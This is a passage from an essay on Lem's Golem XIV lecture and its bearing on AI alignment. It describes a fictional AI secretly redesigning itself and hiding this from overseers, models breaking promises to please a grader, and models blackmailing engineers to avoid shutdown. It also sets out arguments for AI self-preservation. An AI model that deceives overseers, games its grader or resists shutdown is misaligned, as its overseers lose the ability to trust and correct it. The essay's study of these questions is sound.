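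They also doubt that a step must be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken it and died out, or the first to succeed may have occupied the niche and prevented others from evolving to fill it. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis only once. Then researchers found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out early, we might never have heard of them.

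This makes Golem's conclusion more plausible than Gould or Carter would allow, but Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model and don't claim that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Their alternative also requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely, and it leaves 400 million years in which animals had enough oxygen but almost none developed anything like human technology. Golem could be right about the odds, but its argument from patience gives no reason to think so.

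### An excess of zeal

Under the third viewpoint Golem turns to the future. It says science has worshipped the brain and overlooked the code, which is far more powerful as an "author of all possible things". Human beings were supposed to use their intelligence to pass the code on, and they "accomplished that task too well". They used the whole planet's energies for their own growth until they endangered the biosphere that supported them. Golem compares them to an inexperienced parasite that kills its host and dies with it, and attributes this to "an excess of zeal".

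The charge fit 1973, when the world's population was growing by about 2% a year. Since then the average number of children per woman has fallen from more than four to a little over two, and more than half of all countries are below the level that keeps a population steady. Consumption has kept rising and still threatens the biosphere, but it's hard to describe people who are having fewer children as zealous for the code.

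Golem expects a revolt next. Within a century, "and that is a conservative estimate", people will take over the code and use it as a general technology. They will grow machines from artificial embryos, store libraries in atoms and eventually leave proteins behind. Evolution could use only designs that passed the code on. Golem thinks human engineers, who won't care whether their products do so, will open up possibilities that evolution never reached, but that the human mind is too small to explore them.

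### The crossroads

Golem illustrates the choice with a signpost from a fable: "Turn left and forfeit your head. Turn right and perish." The traveller can't go back.

Turning left means accepting help from a higher intelligence. People would get the results of its knowledge without the knowledge itself, which "will not fit into your intellects". They would become wards, like children who never grow up. Turning right means becoming a higher intelligence. Golem says the brain is already close to the limit of what its materials allow, so this would mean giving up the body and ceasing to be natural man. People can also refuse both and stay at the crossroads, but those who can see the limits of their minds will feel like prisoners, and Golem predicts "sterile despondency".

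Golem offers no proof for the lecture's claims. It says that it couldn't fit the proofs into human language, so it "spoke categorically, without trying to support my points". Earlier, it declined to prove that intelligence was probable, saying that this would take months.

The lecture doesn't prove that its three options are exhaustive, and they are exhaustive only if some doubtful assumptions hold. One is that people can never learn what a stronger mind knows. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues took patterns of play from AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, and showed examples to four grandmasters. All four then did better on similar positions. The researchers had kept only patterns that another program could learn from examples, so there may be others that nobody could teach. Still, the grandmasters learned some of what AlphaZero knew, and a person who learns part of what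 a higher intelligence knows is more a pupil than a ward.

Golem also assumes that humanity must choose as one. Some people might remake themselves while others accepted help or stayed as they were, and the real difficulty would then be living together. Wojewoda suggests that technology could instead generate possible solutions, with people remaining responsible for choosing among them. He thinks current AI won't rid civilisation of its problems, and he draws part of his case from elsewhere in *Golem XIV*, where Golem says it could prevent genetic weapons, but only by stopping biological engineering, and with it the hope of new medicines and better harvests. A stronger mind can't remove that trade-off, though it might help people see it.

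Another option is deliberate restraint. Jarzębski finds in Lem's later fiction the idea that a civilisation might use technology in moderation, and mainly to limit itself. Golem would call this stagnation. But the civilisations in Lem's stories that gain unlimited power can remake themselves endlessly, so they lose their identity, run out of things to want and become idle. People already live with limits they know about, including death, and not everyone despairs.

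Lem was less dramatic when writing in his own voice. *What Did Lem Think Over?* (Dzida, Jędrejek and Łukasik, 2022) describes the plan in *Summa technologiae* for "autoevolution", or human redesign of the human body. Lem expected the changes to come gradually and did not believe in final solutions, because he found it hard to imagine people declaring any stage to be the last. Golem agrees that the change will be gradual, and says this will make it less terrible. But gradual change may let people stop or change direction along the way, which Golem's image of the signpost rules out.

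### How far did Lem agree?

Lem accepted much of Golem's account of man's accidental origin. He also accepted the idea that individuals serve the code, though he thought Golem exaggerated it. He disagreed with Golem about what people should become. Golem considers human emotions and moral principles that come from the Gospels redundant, and Lem wrote that "of course" he did not share this view. He also denied ever advocating that people abandon their humanity, and said that nobody could seriously express such a view.

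Yet in the same statement Lem called Golem's opinions "generally mine" and compared the book to a magnifying projector, whose images would match his own views if scaled down. This can't be true of all Golem's opinions, since scaling down contempt for emotion wouldn't turn it into respect. The comparison makes more sense if Lem agreed with Golem's account of what is wrong with the human mind but not with its proposed remedy.

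Even the cure is less clear than Lem's summary suggests. Golem says it won't urge autoevolution on anyone, "which would be ridiculous", and presents the future as a forecast. But it ends by saying that "in casting off man, man will save himself", which sounds very much like a recommendation.

Owczarek also finds a recommendation in the lecture, that humanity should improve itself through genetic modification and cognitive enhancement. She reduces the crossroads to two outcomes. Humanity can submit to the machines and decline, or discard human nature and try to match them. In her view, Lem uses Golem to state his own belief that the body is an obstacle to reason. She objects that some of our mental abilities work only through a body. Lem's defence of emotion suggests that he would have had some sympathy with this objection, and makes it doubtful that he held the belief she attributes to him.

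Wojewoda, too, assumes that Golem speaks for Lem. He describes reason as a guard that keeps evolution out of dead ends, but in the lecture evolution has no guard, and the brain has the much smaller role of watching over the tissues of a single body.

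## Does the lecture describe the AI alignment problem?

AI alignment researchers try to build systems that pursue what their makers intended, and they call a system misaligned when it doesn't. Golem describes something very like misalignment twice, first in a thought experiment about evolution and then in a remark about itself.

### Two bad investments

In the thought experiment, celestial engineers wanted the code copied reliably but got a planet that put the reasoning power of a thousand Golems into ontology, the study of what exists. Soon afterwards, Golem admits that the argument also applies to itself. It says it cost the United States a fortune, "yet I do not do what my designers expected", and calls itself "the result of a bad investment".

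Golem made this comparison earlier in the lecture and then withdrew it. It told its listeners that a mind that began as a mistake need not be ashamed, since Golem began as one too, but then called this "a bad analogy" because evolution's workmanship had declined. That objection concerns only the quality of the work, so the two cases are still alike in that neither mind does what the process behind it favoured.

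In the foreword, Creve explains how the designers tried to prevent this. They gave the machines fixed values, including the national interest, the principles of the Constitution and obedience to the President. They built obedience into the machines' structure, as evolution builds in the sex drive, rather than teaching the values as people teach ethics. They reasoned that people can change their opinions but can't will away an urge.

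Professor Eldon Patch warns that this won't work. Even a machine built this way may cross an "axiological threshold" (axiology is the theory of values) and question every principle its makers gave it. If it can't oppose a command directly, it can find a way around it. The White House dismisses Patch. In 2019 a computer of "unimpeachable morals" passes its tests for subversion, and the first Golem goes into service the next year without mass protest.

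Patch proves right, and the tests are little help. Golem XIV gradually took over its own construction and told nobody, according to an introduction that Lem attributes to a retired general, Thomas B. Fuller II. When a congressional committee asks about this, Golem cites Daedalus, who "declined to inform Minos of certain properties of feather and wax".

| | Humans | Golem XIV |
|---|---|---|
| The makers' aim | None, as there were no makers | A loyal strategist that keeps America supreme |
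| The selection criterion | Passing on the code | Apparently intelligence |
| The means of control | Urges such as hunger and sexual desire | Obedience that works like an urge |
| What the mind pursues | Food, love, status, knowledge and much else | Knowledge |

The Pentagon apparently selected the machines for intelligence and not for loyalty, since Creve calls their breeding an "invisible evolution of reason" and mentions no test of loyalty during it. The Pentagon did want loyalty, but hoped to instill it later, when the machine was educated and given its values. Evolution had no intentions for humans to depart from, so only Golem is misaligned in the literal sense.

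### The same comparison in alignment research

Alignment researchers have often compared AI training with evolution. The best-known technical version of this comparison is in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues. They consider a training process that searches for a system that scores well and happens to find one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. That goal may differ from the criterion used to select the system, and they call the task of making the two match "inner alignment". Humans are their example. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet hardly anyone tries to make their own genes more common.

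Hubinger and his colleagues also suggest why this happens. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having descendants. Avoiding pain requires no such calculation. Selection therefore tends to produce minds that pursue stand-ins for fitness that are easier to judge, such as avoiding pain.

Lem also expresses this idea, but in Golem's second lecture, which he published in 1981. Golem says that people who can't see why the body needs food or sex will be driven to them "by a feeling ignorant of its true goal". It adds that an animal with varied enough behaviour can satisfy the feeling without serving the body's purpose. People do this when they have sex using contraception.

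Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the argument further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar when sugar meant energy, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only the selection criterion could not have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce aims that are just as hard to foresee, and they argue that a superhuman AI with such aims would kill everyone. Golem would accept the point about prediction, because it called humanity "utterly unforeseeable", but it denies that machines like itself are a danger.

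No alignment writer appears to have discussed the lecture, so the comparison is a reader's interpretation. The closest references are to Lem's other works. A post on the Alignment Forum, *AI safety in the age of neural networks*, discusses a prediction he made in 1959. In 2025 Yudkowsky published *On Fleshling Safety*, a dialogue between two machines named Klurl and Trapaucius, after Trurl and Klapaucius in Lem's *The Cyberiad*.

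The Polish journalist Wojciech Orliński (2026), in the *Polityka* article *AI, czyli scenariusze końca świata*, guesses that Lem inspired researchers' warnings about AI. He points out that Lem is popular in Silicon Valley and that two leading researchers, Wojciech Zaremba and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, are Polish. Some researchers have therefore probably read Lem, but this doesn't show that their warnings came from him. Lem's main work on the subject, *Summa technologiae*, also had no complete English translation until 2014, according to the blog post *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*. *Golem XIV* had been available in English for thirty years by then, but its machine promises not to hurt anyone, so it would be an odd source for a warning that AI may kill us all.

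The same ideas were also available from other sources. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Creve names in the foreword, warned that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Dawkins ended the original edition of *The Selfish Gene* by describing a revolt much like the one Golem predicts: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators."

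### Did evolution fail?

Golem itself raises a difficulty for the comparison by pointing out that there were no celestial engineers whose aim humans could have betrayed. In 2023 the researcher Kaj Sotala made a related criticism of how alignment writers describe evolution. In his view, selection favours particular traits, and genetic fitness measures how strongly it favours them. For example, selection favoured a liking for sweetness where sweet fruit was worth finding, and people still have that liking. On this account, people's surroundings have changed, but the human mind hasn't strayed from its target.

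This removes some of the mystery but not the practical worry, because a habit that served its purpose in training can do harm elsewhere, whether or not anyone calls it a betrayal. Sotala's point does undermine the picture of evolution as a developer whose product escaped, which fits the Pentagon much better.

Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, also from 2023, that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard. There are more than eight billion humans and at most about 300,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of over 25,000 to one. If we treat evolution as a process for aligning brains with reproduction, it seems to have worked very well.

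Golem agrees about the past, since its complaint about our "excess of zeal" is that we served the code too well. But Cannell is counting results, and the dispute is about motives. A man who wanted above all to spread his genes would be eager to donate sperm, yet many clinics struggle to find donors. For most of history people could pursue sex, status and comfort and have children as a consequence. Contraception let them pursue these without having children, and birth rates fell. Golem expects people to break fully with the code only when they can rewrite it and no longer care whether their creations copy it. That hasn't happened, so Cannell's numbers are still good evidence that a mind with the wrong motives can produce the right results for a very long time, though they are weaker evidence about what it will do with new powers.

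Quintin Pope, another critic of the analogy, argues that evolution and AI training work differently. Genes can't specify a person's thoughts directly. The genome has 3.1 billion letters, each holding two bits of information, and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so even if every letter described the brain, there would be only one bit for every 16,000 connections. Genes have to work indirectly, by setting up ways of learning and feelings of reward, and people learn the rest from experience. AI training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts the model's connections themselves towards the outputs that developers want. Pope also thinks the ice cream example is misleading. People come to love ice cream by eating and enjoying it, so the modern diet is further training, and its result is unsurprising.

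This is the best of the three objections, and the lecture supports it. Golem says the brain never learned its purpose because the code had no way to disclose it. Developers can tell a mind its purpose. But being able to adjust its connections doesn't guarantee control over its aims, because training usually judges a mind by its outputs. If two aims lead to the same outputs on every example, the adjustments can't favour the right one.

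### A deputy that knows

A language model can read about its makers and about the programs that grade its work, whereas the code's deputy in the lecture has no such knowledge of what made it. Researchers have begun to test how this knowledge affects a model's behavior.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's model o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The training run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. To test the model's honesty, the researchers took one version from early in the run and one from late in it, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on thousands of invented documents. In each pair, one copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while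 OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete a coding task.

Early in training, the model broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 24% when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

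The later model might have been easier to influence in general. To check, the researchers used trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, to compare the grader's influence with that of users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tests and doubtful on others. The tests used unfinished versions of one model, so they provide little evidence about how a released product behaves.

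Even so, the result is almost the opposite of the human case. People who learn that selection favoured reproduction seldom adopt reproduction as their goal, whereas o3 leaned further towards whatever it thought the grader favoured. This is still misalignment, because AI models, unlike evolved humans, have makers whose intentions can differ from the criterion used in training. Telling a model what it is selected for may only teach it to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification.

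Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may help more. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model misbehaved 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas where it could advance its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

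They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The effect also carried over better to a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on the examples resembling the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in that kind of audit.

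Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical examples, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been given beforehand.

Golem's builders copied evolution and installed the urge without the reasons, which is roughly the method that worked worst in the experiments with Claude. They had a motive, though, since a mind that understands the reasons for its values may find them unconvincing, which is Patch's threshold. The experiments can't settle that worry, because Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't rebuilding itself into something far cleverer than its teachers. A low score on such tests is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned what graders like could get one without accepting any of the reasons.

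### Why doesn't Golem fight back?

Golem tells its audience that a war with the machine is "your mistaken notion". It says that people may smash it and "It will not counterattack; it will not even defend itself", but that it won't demonstrate this. Creve adds that Golem has no interest in power, and concludes that humanity is in no danger from such machines. Lem needs this to be true because a machine fighting for its life would not suit the role of lecturer, but the lecture doesn't explain why it would be true.

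He could have argued, as Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun did in 2019, that animals want to survive and dominate because natural selection gave them those drives, and that a machine needn't have them. Golem likewise treats the instinct for self-preservation as something humans inherited from evolution. But the argument fits Golem badly, because its ancestors were bred for dozens of generations inside a computer network, and that process might well have favoured machines that were good at surviving.

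The usual reply to Zador and LeCun is an argument made by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and later by Nick Bostrom. They argued that almost any aim gives a capable system reasons to stay in existence, gather resources and keep its aim from being changed, even if the system has no drives. Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a machine can bring about any one of ten outcomes, and nine of them require it to keep running. If we assign values to the outcomes at random, the chance that being switched off has the highest value is one in ten. With a thousand outcomes, all but one of which require it to keep running, the chance is one in a thousand. Training doesn't assign aims at random, so these aren't the odds for any actual system, but they show why a machine with no fear of death can still have a reason to survive.

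Golem does have an aim. Creve describes a curiosity that "nothing can restrain or destroy", and Golem could not keep learning if it were blown up. Golem also behaves much as Omohundro would expect. It makes itself more intelligent, conceals this until its builders can no longer control it, and later gets MIT to put a thick radiation shield over it. The book's afterword says Golem doesn't try to rule people because it thinks force is as useless for improving humanity as for solving a problem in geometry, but that gives it no reason to let someone destroy it. Golem might care that the truth is known and not mind who knows it, but Lem never says so.

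Kutasov and colleagues recall tests in which present-day models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. This doesn't prove that the models reasoned that they had to survive to achieve a goal. The researchers think Claude was largely falling back on what it had learned before its safety training, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI. When they trained a model on new stories about well-behaved AI, it misbehaved less.

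Lem did not make every machine in the book harmless. The afterword, supposedly written by Creve's colleague Richard Popp in 2047, describes a group that tries to blow up Golem and Honest Annie, a more powerful machine that had stopped answering people. The brakes jam on the group's truck, a radio fails, two members come down with meningitis, others are caught in a fire, and finally the dynamite goes off early and kills four of them. Popp can't prove it, but he believes that Annie was responsible and felt no more hostility than a person brushing away flies.
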